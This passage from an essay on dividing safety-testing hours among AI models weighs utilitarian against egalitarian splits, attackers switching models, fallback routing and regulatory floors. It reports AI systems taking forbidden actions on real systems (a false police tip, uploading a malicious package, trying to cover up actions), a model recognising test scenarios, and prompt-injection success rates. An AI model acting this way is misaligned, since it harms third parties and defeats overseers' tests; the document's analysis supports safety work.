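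A correction of that kind can be valuable even if it repairs nothing. In the earlier case, a lab divided 100 hours in the belief that B's baseline was 20, when it was really 100 like A's, and so left 98.7 points of risk. If 10 hours of interpretability had revealed the true baseline, the lab could have divided the other 90 equally and left 81.3 points, about 17 fewer. If the estimate of 20 had been right, the check would have wasted 10 hours and left about 3.5 more points of risk. The check is therefore worth making if the chance of such an error is above roughly one in six, assuming that it always gives the right answer. With a less reliable tool, the chance would have to be higher.

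### Missing figures and the December 2026 priorities

Interpretability seems to have no data comparable to AISI's breaking times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave every trial the same number of tokens, so their results can't be used to estimate how success grows with effort. They also report that turning raw white-box output into usable tools took "significant iteration", but don't say how many hours. There is nearly as little evidence on transfer. Anthropic has used the same kind of pipeline on successive models, which shows that a method can be reused, but nobody seems to have directly measured how much a tool or finding from one frontier model saves on the next. The AuditBench results give reason for caution, since tools that helped on some versions of a single base model did harm on others. A lab that wants a value for q will have to record it, along with the hours spent on set-up and the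 hours spent on use.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to fully understand how neural networks work. Over the past year, it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

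One of Lindsey's reasons is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If reading a model's words reveals less each year, an hour of interpretability work becomes more valuable by comparison, even if the tools don't improve, so the AuditBench ranking of black-box over white-box tools may not last.

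Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real targets or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Nobody can schedule this work in advance, and a team without a working tool for the model involved has to set one up before it can start. This is a reason to build tools for widely used models before the expected findings alone would justify the effort.

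The shorter horizon also suits the pace of releases. Suppose a tool takes 40 hours to set up and then removes 4 points an hour, when other work would remove 2. Ignoring diminishing returns, researchers forgo 80 points during set-up and need 40 hours of use to make them up. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 as its newest model after ten weeks. One researcher using the tool for four hours a week would only just have made up the lost points by then, although the tool would keep some value for as long as the older model stayed in service.

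## Adjusting for attackers and requests that move between models

The calculations so far assume that each risk belongs to one model, so A's 100 points stay with A however badly B is protected. That is reasonable for accidents, such as a model deleting the wrong files, but not for deliberate misuse. If one model refuses to help someone with a cyberattack, that person can try another, often from the same account. Requests can also move without the user doing anything, because some of Anthropic's models pass flagged requests to an older model.

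### When every attacker can choose

In the earlier 200-hour example, models A and B both had a baseline risk of 100, and their response rates were 0.04 and 0.01. The utilitarian split gave A 68 hours and B 132, leaving residual risks of 6.7 and 26.6. The egalitarian split gave A 40 hours and B 160, leaving a residual risk of 20.2 on each.

Now let a single group of attackers have access to both models, and read each residual risk as the expected harm if the whole group used that model. After the utilitarian split, attackers who know where they will do best all use B, and the expected harm is 26.6. After the egalitarian split they gain nothing by choosing, and the harm is 20.2. In general,

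expected harm = the larger of the two residual risks

An hour spent on the safer of two models is wasted, because attackers all use the other one. Moving hours to the less safe model reduces harm until the two models have equal residual risk. A utilitarian who wants only to minimize total harm therefore equalizes residual risk, as an egalitarian would.

Equal hours would be the worst of the three choices here. Giving each model 100 hours lowers A's residual risk to 1.8 but B's only to 36.8, so every attacker goes to B.

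### When only some attackers choose

Many people who misuse a model probably never compare it with others. They use the one they already have, or give up when it refuses. Let s be the share of attackers who choose freely, and let the rest be spread evenly over the two models. The expected harm is then

s · (larger residual risk) + (1 − s) · (average residual risk)

Under the utilitarian split, harm rises from the average of 16.7 when nobody chooses a model to 26.6 when everybody does. Under the egalitarian split, it is 20.2 for any s. The two splits give equal harm when s is about 35 per cent, and the egalitarian split does better above that.

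| Share choosing freely | Harm, utilitarian split | Harm, equal residual risk | Best hours on A, B | Harm, best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7 | 20.2 | 68, 132 | 16.7 |
| 20% | 18.6 | 20.2 | 60, 140 | 18.4 |
| 35% | 20.1 | 20.2 | 53, 147 | 19.4 |
| 60% | 22.6 | 20.2 | 40, 160 | 20.2 |
| 100% | 26.6 | 20.2 | 40, 160 | 20.2 |

For any share between 0 and 60 per cent, the best split lies between the two rules. B attracts all the free choosers and half of the others, so its residual risk has a weight of (1 + s)/2 in the total, and A's has a weight of (1 − s)/2. The lab does best when an hour removes the same weighted risk from each model, which requires

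B's residual risk / A's residual risk = 4 · (1 − s) / (1 + s)

The 4 is the ratio of the response rates. The right-hand side falls to 1 when s reaches 60 per cent, and from there on equal residual risk is best. The in-between split helps most when s is 35 per cent, but even then it reduces the harm by only about 4 per cent compared with either rule.

Both thresholds depend on how unequally the models respond to testing. If A responded only twice as fast as B, the egalitarian split would overtake the utilitarian one at 17 per cent and become the best split at 33 per cent. If A responded ten times as fast, the figures would be 58 and 82 per cent. The budget doesn't affect either threshold as long as it exceeds about 35 hours, the point above which the utilitarian rule gives B some of the hours.

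The answer changes again when testers can barely improve one of the models. In the earlier variant where testers could not remove 70 of B's 100 points, the utilitarian split left 2.5 points on A and 80.2 on B, and the egalitarian split left 74.4 on each. The egalitarian split does better only if more than 85 per cent of attackers choose freely. If they do, the lab would gain more by restricting access to B, or withdrawing it, than by either division of the hours.

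No published estimate of s for AI misuse seems to exist. A lab can check whether an account blocked by one of its models tries the same request on another of its models, but it cannot follow the person to a competitor. In the original example, planning for attackers who stay put adds 6.5 points of harm if they all choose freely, while planning for free choice adds only 3.5 if none of them do.

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, found a similar imbalance in a model with the same structure. They divided $675 million of US security grants among 47 urban areas, using the exponential formula and assuming a terrorist who might or might not respond to the defences. When the terrorist was certain to respond and defence was at its least cost-effective, the best plan protected only six areas. It reduced the expected loss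 from an attack on each of the six to about $21 million; for New York, the loss would otherwise have been $413 million. The other 41 areas got nothing because the expected loss from an attack on any of them was below $21 million even without defences.

In Shan and Zhuang's main comparisons, planning for a responsive terrorist was the better choice unless the chance of an unresponsive one exceeded 73 per cent. When they also varied the budget, this threshold never fell below 58 per cent, although they acknowledge that it can drop below 50 per cent in extreme cases. The plans for the two types of terrorist were identical when an unresponsive terrorist was equally likely to attack any of the 47 areas. This is another instance of Mill's observation, because every area had the same response rate.

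### What attackers see and what they want

The egalitarian answer still applies when an attacker's gain is not the lab's loss. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studied a defender who divides resources among several sites before an attacker picks one. Even in this case, the defender's best plan is to make the attacker's best available payoff as small as possible. The lab would therefore level the attacker's payoffs across models rather than its own losses. A criminal seeking ransom may rank the models differently from a lab that counts damage.

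In Powell's model, the defender moves first and the attacker responds. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), in discussing patrols that attackers cannot identify, warns that the usual solution for such games is appropriate only if the attacker can watch what the defender does. Otherwise the two sides in effect choose at the same time, and the right solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's.

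*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that in a large class of these games, any strategy that is best for a defender who moves first is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, which makes the distinction less worrying. This holds if a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group, as testers' hours seem to do. Attackers never see how a lab divides those hours, but they can see which models fail and tell one another. When a jailbreak is public, this information is a good substitute for observing the defences, though it is of little help to someone who tries a single model once.

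In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) lets the defender be unsure what attackers value, and finds that a target can be "too secure". For example, thieves might hide instructions in web pages to make a model leak its user's data. Shops mostly use model A and hospitals mostly use model B. A leak is worth the same to the thieves either way, but it does 1 point of harm at a shop and 10 at a hospital. If an attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time on A and 10 per cent on B, the thieves attack B, and each attempt does 1 point of expected harm. If the lab had left A at 12 per cent, they would have attacked A, and each attempt would have done 0.12 points of expected harm.

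The shops' customers could fairly object to being used as a decoy, and a lab would need to be confident about attackers' preferences before trying something similar. Still, the example shows why the last hours spent on an already secure model can do more harm than good. Bier's model excludes hackers who prefer the most secure system for the challenge, and jailbreakers who race to break each new release seem to be hackers of this kind.

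The outcome also depends on who controls the hours. Bier finds that when each target has its own defender, the defenders together spend more than a single one would and still end up worse off, because each gains by pushing attackers onto the others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about separate contributors, but for goods that everyone shares and whose total amount is the smallest amount anyone provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. People still provide too little of these goods, but the shortfall tends to be much smaller than when contributions add up.

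When attackers can choose freely among a lab's models, the models form such a chain. If every model's team is responsible for harm done by the whole lab, the teams are in Hirshleifer's position, and each has reason to keep up with the others. If each team is responsible only for incidents on its own model, the teams are in Bier's position, as competing companies usually are.

### Models outside the contest, and models outside the lab

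Weak safeguards matter only on a model capable enough to help an attacker. A small model may be easy to jailbreak and still carry little residual risk, because it adds nothing to what a search engine offers. In the 200-hour example, a third model with a baseline of 15 would get no hours under the egalitarian rule, because even if it were untested, attackers would prefer A or B at 20.2. How capable a model must be depends on the attacker's aim. A model too weak to plan an intrusion may still be able to write a convincing fraudulent email, so a lab has to compare models separately for each kind of misuse.

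Restricting access can also remove a model from attackers' options. An attacker who could use Mythos 5.2 would presumably choose it over Fable 5.2, but Anthropic gives it only to approved applicants. That protection depends largely on vetting applicants and securing their accounts, which red-teaming the model's refusals does not measure.

Malicious users could also "shop around" among companies, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026 they tested several companies' models against a set of readily available attacks. The cost of breaking the models varied by more than a hundredfold, and they found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

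An outside model limits what a lab can achieve by levelling its own risks. Suppose free choosers could do 25 points of harm with a competitor's model. With A and B at 20.2 each, they would go to the competitor, so equal residual risk would reduce the harm they do from 26.6 to 25, not to 20.2. The lab could get the same reduction by moving about six hours from A to B instead of 28. If the competitor's model allowed 30 points, the lab could not reduce the harm these attackers do, however it divided its 200 hours, and the utilitarian split would be best for everyone else.

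The lab's own records would look far better than this. At 25 points, levelling the risks removes every free chooser from its models, so a lab that counts only harm done through its own products would record a fall from 26.6 to zero. Bier models the outside option from that self-interested position. As the outside option improves from a low level, defence becomes more valuable because it can lead attackers to leave. Once the outside option is good enough, most attackers stay away anyway and further defence adds little. A lab concerned with the public's safety should subtract the harm that moves elsewhere from the reduction it records.

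A company's safeguards are still useful when an equally capable open-weight model is available. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who can run a model on a single processor at about one token per second, while a company serves the same weights at 100 tokens per second. Speed and better supporting software can help an attacker even when the model is no better. The outside option is therefore the harm people can do with the open model on the equipment they have, which may be much less than its test scores suggest.

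Accidents do not move between models in response to protection. If an agent wipes a customer's database, it does so on whichever model the customer was using, however well other models are protected. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares risks from chance with risks from an adversary, assuming that each unit of resources has a constant effect. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they do the most good, while the best policy against an adversary spreads them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing resources in proportion.

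A lab should keep two baseline risks for each model, one for misuse that can move to another model and one for everything else. Misaligned behaviour belongs in the second, along with accidents, because a model that works around its restrictions does not switch between the lab's products as an attacker can. Much interpretability work looks for misaligned behaviour, while red-teaming for jailbreaks is mostly about misuse. The same lab could therefore have good reason to divide its interpretability hours by the utilitarian rule and its jailbreak red-teaming hours by equal residual risk.

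Some defences cover every model at once. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes border defence and intelligence, which can protect all the sites together. A lab's rough equivalent is banning an attacker's account, which blocks that account from both A and B, so the attacker can't move to a weaker model on the same service.

### Fable's fallback

Anthropic's products automatically move some requests between models. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers passed flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, along with suspected distillation, meaning attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers. Fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved this fallback, but they included many of the requests that most concern a safety team.

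Someone who asked Fable 5 for malware and triggered the classifier would thus get whatever Opus 4.8 provided, so work on Opus 4.8 protected people from misuse that began on either model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Opus 4.8 has 20 points of residual risk from people who use it directly and 10 from requests that Fable passes on. At a response rate of 0.02, an hour of testing removes 0.4 points from the first group and 0.2 from the second, for a total of 0.6. On another model with the same response rate and 25 points of its own, an hour removes 0.5. A lab that counted the redirected requests as Fable's risk would credit an hour on Opus 4.8 with only 0.4 points and would mistakenly choose the other model.

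The fallback gives little to attackers who choose their model freely, since they could always have used Opus 4.8 directly. It matters for other attackers, whose requests it moves to a model they might never have tried. Moving those requests is safer only if Opus 4.8 also refuses them or is much less useful to the attackers. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded far more often on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5, so the fallback's safety seems to depend heavily on Opus 4.8 being less capable.

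A lab therefore has to test the two models as a pair. In one of the launch evaluations, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, but Anthropic had run it in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to the other model, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result is evidence of how well Fable's classifiers recognise such tasks, but it doesn't measure how much help a user could have got from the two models together.

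Fable 5.2 still sends flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the same now holds for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and Opus 5 also receives flagged requests about chemistry and a narrow set about building frontier language models. All three Fable models block attempts to extract their reasoning rather than passing them to another model. An hour spent on Opus 4.8's hacking safeguards therefore still protects against misuse that starts on Fable 5.2, while an hour spent on biology safeguards has to go to Opus 5.

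The links also form a chain. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which block a request or pass it to a less capable model. For Opus 5, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is therefore a fallback for three Fable models and at least one newer Opus. A lab that ranked its models by age or direct use would give it too few hours.

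How much risk moves between models depends on the product. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. After a switch, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. A lab needs its own traffic logs to know how many of Fable's flagged requests to count towards Opus 4.8.

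## Setting a minimum for every model

The utilitarian formula gives a model no hours if its first hour would achieve less than an hour spent elsewhere. This does no harm if the estimates behind the formula are right, but if they are wrong, nobody finds out because nobody is testing the model. A floor guards against this by giving every model a minimum number of hours, or a minimum set of tests, whatever the formula says.

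### Enough instead of equal

Suppose three models have residual risks of 5, 12 and 30 points, and a lab considers anything above 20 unacceptable. An egalitarian would work on the third model until its risk fell to 12, then on the second and third together until both reached 5, and then on all three. A lab that only wants every model to be safe enough would work on the third until its risk fell to 20, then spend the remaining hours wherever they removed the most risk, regardless of the gaps between models. This second approach follows sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough and that inequality above that level does not matter in itself.

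The principle also leads to a different allocation when testers can barely improve a model. In the earlier example, testers could not remove 70 of B's 100 points, yet the egalitarian rule assigned nearly all the hours to B. No number of hours could bring B down to a limit of 20, so a lab with that limit would have to restrict or withdraw B, and could then spend the hours on A.

A floor on hours is only one way to keep a model's residual risk below a limit. Twenty hours of testing may leave a dangerous model far above the limit, while a model with few users and little ability may be below it with no testing. But a floor is much easier to check, because a lab can count hours and tests but can only estimate risk.

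### How a safety regulator combines two rules

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, uses both a minimum and a weighing of costs. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes an equity-based criterion, which starts from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection and usually leads to a limit on the risk any one person may face. It also describes a utility-based criterion, which compares the benefit of a further precaution with its cost. HSE applies the equity-based criterion to the highest risks and relies mostly on the utility-based criterion for lower ones.

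| Yearly risk of death to one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in rare cases |
| From there down to 1 in a million | Tolerable if kept as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

Suppose 1,000 workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2,000, and a new guard rail would halve it. The rail would prevent one death every four years on average. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the rail is worth about £250,000 a year. The risk is already below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers, so the decision depends on the rail's cost, although a regulator can favour safety by requiring the rail unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If the workers faced a risk of 1 in 500, the employer would normally have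 to bring it below the limit or stop the work, whatever the cost.

HSE sees drawbacks in both criteria. Equity-based limits often lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, which overstates risks and can make protection disproportionately expensive. Utility-based weighing sets no upper bound on the risk a person may have to bear.

The right to protection belongs to people, and a lab could forget this by looking only at the average risk to its users. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is broadly acceptable by HSE's standard. HSE still took action, because landlords who skipped safety checks were putting their tenants at above-average risk. A lab that relies on the average could similarly overlook the people who depend on its least tested model.

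The opposite mistake is to apply the limit to each model separately. If 15 models each expose the same person to a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the total is about 1 in 6,700, which is above HSE's limit for the public even though each model is well below it. HSE avoids this problem for accidents that could kill many people at once by treating all the chemical units one company controls at one location as a single activity.

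A lab can borrow this structure more easily than the figures. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, based on what the government had tolerated around one group of industrial sites. HSE warns that this limit may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam, and an engineered pandemic differs even more from an industrial accident. Anthropic also rates catastrophic risk in words such as "low" and "very low", which nobody can compare with a figure such as 1 in 10,000.

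HSE's numerical limits rarely matter in practice, because most industries are already well within them. Much of the protection comes from established good practice, which HSE expects as a minimum whatever the estimated risk. A standard set of tests for every model would work similarly. For sites that handle dangerous substances, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* requires more thorough justification when the risk is higher. An operator whose risks are broadly acceptable can point to relevant, up-to-date codes and good practice, while one with higher risks has to make a case specific to the site.

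### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. For each model, the company promises to report test results, safeguards and the remaining risk. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. It must do the same within 30 days for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or of automating AI research. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

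This minimum applies to analysis. Anthropic does not promise any number of hours or tests for each model, and a small model may get only a paragraph explaining why the conclusions about a larger one apply to it.

A Risk Report can also come long after a model's release. The report published on August 14, 2026 describes Anthropic's models as of July 15, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes was before the release of Opus 5. If Anthropic takes the full six months to publish its next report, Opus 5 will have been in service for nearly seven months before a Risk Report covers it. The Opus 5 system card fills part of the gap, but it relies partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. Three weeks later, the company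 raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low. An assessment that relies on another model's rating has to be revisited whenever that rating changes.

Grouping models carries a similar danger. Anthropic's February 2026 case that its models could not yet automate AI research covered Opus 4.6 and all its less capable models. METR reviewed the case and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That left the less capable models without an adequate published argument too, even if the conclusion was more plausible for them.

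Anthropic's earlier policies were closer to HSE's equity-based criterion. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer promises to keep absolute risk below a fixed, acceptable level regardless of what competitors do, because a developer that paused alone might let less careful ones take the lead. It still promises to analyse every public model and reports the absolute risk, but it now explains whether the benefits justify that risk, which is a utility-based test.

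OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied full testing more closely to advances in capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, but covers incremental updates and distilled models only if they prove unexpectedly more capable. It also separates automated tests, which can run on many models, from slower investigations by experts. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

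OpenAI also generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computing power in parallel, according to an online summary of the *GPT-5.5 System Card*. It tests Pro separately where the extra computing power could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This is a sensible way to save hours, as long as somebody checks which risks the extra power affects.

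### What the law requires for each model

GovAI points out that the main laws on frontier AI build on company frameworks of this kind, which may explain why the laws also concentrate on the most capable models.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a legal minimum for testing. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (red-teaming). A model below the threshold is normally exempt, even if it has more users than a model above it.

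The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with EU law, allows lighter treatment for "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks than a model the company has already assessed in full. The company must also have no reason to expect that differences in design, abilities or safeguards will increase the risk. It can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. Even a model that qualifies must be run on the benchmarks, so they set a small minimum of testing.

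American states have mostly required developers to produce documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model or substantially change an existing one, they must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

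The European, Californian and New York rules describe tasks and documents but let the company decide how many hours to spend. A lab could comply with all of them and still give a small or old model almost no expert attention. The Illinois audits may make it harder to neglect a model quietly, but probably only if the company has committed to something for that model in its own framework.

### A top model and a smaller one

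Two system cards that Anthropic published in 2026 show these choices in practice. The June card for Sonnet 5 and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describe very different amounts of work on the most dangerous abilities.

| Work described | Mythos 5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated biology tests | five | the same five |
| Red-teaming by biology and chemistry experts | yes | no |
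| Trials of how much the model helps people | yes | no |
| Timed research exercise | five biologists, 16 hours | no |
| METR's tests of AI research ability | yes | none listed |
| Automated audit of behaviour | yes | yes |

In effect, Anthropic's minimum for every model is the automated tests, and the most capable models also get experts' time. The research exercise alone would have taken 80 hours of the biologists' time if each had used the full 16 hours. Anthropic says it may omit such work on models that do not push the frontier because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. This is a utilitarian argument, since it implies that an expert's hour is worth most where the answer is in doubt.

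The experts found weaknesses that the automated tests had missed. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. But expert testers reported that it rarely produced new ideas, made errors by factors of ten, and gave figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. These weaknesses were an important reason Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

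Haiku 5.5, released in October, had only automated tests in this area. Anthropic (2026) argues in its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety work, that more capable models had not reached the threshold for developing new weapons, so Haiku 5.5 could not have reached it either. This assumes that the models rank in the same order on every ability, which was not quite true. Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic answers that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences and to complete long research tasks. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on testing Haiku 5.5 itself.

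Anthropic also made up for some of the missing expert work by being cautious. It treats Haiku 5.5 as able to help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and applies the corresponding filters. A lab that makes this kind of assumption can save the hours it would take to test whether it is true, but its filters will block some harmless requests.

Comparing models is much less useful for judging safeguards. AISI found that capability is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. Anthropic did test the small model's safeguards at length.

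| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Hidden instructions succeed within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |

Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more harmful requests than the much more capable Opus 5.5, but attackers who hid instructions in web pages or emails succeeded seven times as often against Haiku. Nobody could have predicted both results from the models' capabilities. A minimum for every model is therefore better justified for tests of safeguards than for expert studies of what a model knows about weapons.

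### The false police tip

The figures for Haiku 4.5 matter because the model is still in service. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (October 2025) calls it "not a frontier model" but recommends it for agentic work, including tasks in which several copies run at once. By the summer of 2026 it was also helping to protect Fable 5, a far more capable model, against distillation. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name, Haiku 4.5 paraphrases some of the text that Fable 5 produces between its actions, so that copiers don't see the original. A flaw in Haiku 4.5 could therefore weaken one of Fable 5's defences.

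In July 2026, Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. In October, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and called the overall impact minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

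The incident is a good argument against ranking models by capability alone. Sending a false report requires access to a web form but no rare expertise. Anthropic writes about Haiku 5.5 that a less capable model can still pose alignment risk. An estimate of baseline risk that focused on weapons and advanced hacking would have ranked Haiku 4.5 near the bottom and missed this kind of failure.

It is much weaker evidence that Haiku 4.5 needed more testing hours. Anthropic has not published how many hours its testers spent on the model, so outsiders can't tell whether they neglected it. Anthropic's top models had accidents too. Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. If heavily studied models also act on real systems without permission, a shortage of hours can't be the whole explanation.

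More hours on the existing tests might have achieved little in any case. Willison (2025) quotes the system card, in which Anthropic declined to report full results for three families of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail, because Haiku 4.5 often said that it recognised them as tests. The company did not trust these tests to show how the model would behave in a real situation, and repeating them for another hundred hours would not have solved that problem.

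Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This minimum safeguard protects against the least studied model as well as the most studied one. The corresponding minimum for testing would be a short check, before any evaluation starts, of which outside systems each model can reach. Evaluators could do this without estimating how capable or well behaved the model is.

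A different lapse is stronger evidence for a minimum. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Even excellent filters and thorough testing of the models would have made no difference in those conversations. A few test requests sent through each channel every month would probably have revealed the gap. The minimum should therefore cover every channel through which people reach a model, as well as every model.

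### When the minimum crowds out better work

Anthropic has found that a policy can require testing too often. Its first policy called for comprehensive evaluations every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic (2026), in the policy's published history, adds that one round finished three days late and benefited from the delay, because teams used the time to improve how they drew out the model's abilities.

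That requirement set a minimum frequency, but a minimum number of hours for each model would draw on the same people. Experts who spend a week confirming that an old model is still unremarkable cannot spend that week on a new one. The work also tends to become routine. If a manager has to show that every model received 20 hours, the easiest way to comply is to run familiar tests that are sure to finish on time, even if those tests stopped distinguishing between models a year ago.

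HSE gives the example that a rule requiring everyone to use the best available technology would oblige furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. Requiring a 16-hour exercise with biologists for each of Anthropic's 15 models would be similarly wasteful, since most of them are less capable than models that have already been through one.

These objections apply mainly to floors that consist of expert hours. Automated tests take far less expert time per model. A few hundred prompts without a failure are good evidence against common failures but, as Kaur's figures showed, almost no evidence against rare ones, so automated tests can't replace experts where a single failure would be catastrophic. People also have to keep the tests current, which is HSE's condition for relying on good practice.

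A lab could therefore run the automated tests and access checks on every model, and call in experts when something about a model changes. Three cases at Anthropic might count: Haiku 4.5 took on a role in another model's defences, Opus 4.8 began to receive the hacking requests that Fable's classifiers had flagged, and Haiku 5.5 did unexpectedly well on part of a biology test. Each would justify a few hours of an expert's time, even though none of the three models was the company's most capable.

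## Computing, checking and revising the split

A spreadsheet can do the arithmetic of dividing next quarter's hours. Most of the work is making the estimates and correcting them as results arrive. The procedure has seven steps.

1. List every model, including unreleased and fallback models. Split a model by domain only where its safeguards or the possible harm differ greatly.
2. Estimate each entry's baseline risk and response rate, and write down a range for both.
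3. Set the floor, and reserve those hours before dividing the rest.
4. Give each remaining hour to the entry with the highest marginal return, until the returns are level or the hours run out.
5. Adjust for linked models. If one model passes requests to another, move the risk from those requests to the model that answers them, then repeat step 4. If attackers can choose freely among several models, level the residual risks of those models instead.
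6. Hold back about a tenth of the hours.
7. After each block of work, update the estimates and assign the next block.

AI red teams tend to neglect the second step. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) recommend that testers quantify how valuable each part of an AI system is and how likely attackers are to exploit it before an exercise starts. They cite a literature review that found this preparation covered in papers on conventional cybersecurity red-teaming but not in papers on AI red-teaming.

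### Getting the two estimates

The baselines only have to be right relative to one another. If a lab doubles all of them, every marginal return doubles too and the split stays the same. Evaluators can therefore judge that A is ten times as dangerous as D without estimating either risk in dollars. They need absolute figures only to check a model against a fixed limit on risk.

When a range is wide, the utilitarian rule needs the average, which may be far from the median. Suppose evaluators think a baseline lies between 1 and 100 points and is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range, such as 5 to 10 or 20 to 40. The median is then 10, but the average is 21.5, because values above 10 can be much further from it than values below.

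The baseline risk and response rate can both be estimated from records of past work, if engineers noted how much risk each repair removed. Suppose testing removed 8 points in the first 20 hours on a model and 6 points in the next 20. Under the exponential formula, each 20-hour block removes the same share of the remaining risk. The second block removed three quarters as much as the first, so each block leaves three quarters of the risk and removes one quarter. The baseline was 8/0.25, or 32 points, and the response rate is ln(8/6)/20, or about 0.014 per hour.

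These estimates are fragile, as a change of one point in the second block shows.

| Points removed in second block | Estimated baseline | Estimated response rate | Value of the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 0.024 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.014 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 64 | 0.007 | 0.33 |

The estimated baseline triples from the top row to the bottom, but the value of the next hour rises by only about two thirds. A lab can therefore know fairly well where its next hour should go while knowing very little about how much risk a model started with. The method also detects only the risk that testers can reach.

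### Four models and 400 hours

The following inputs are invented. A is the most dangerous model, C responds fastest to testing, and D responds slowest.

| Model | Baseline risk | Response rate | Value of the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
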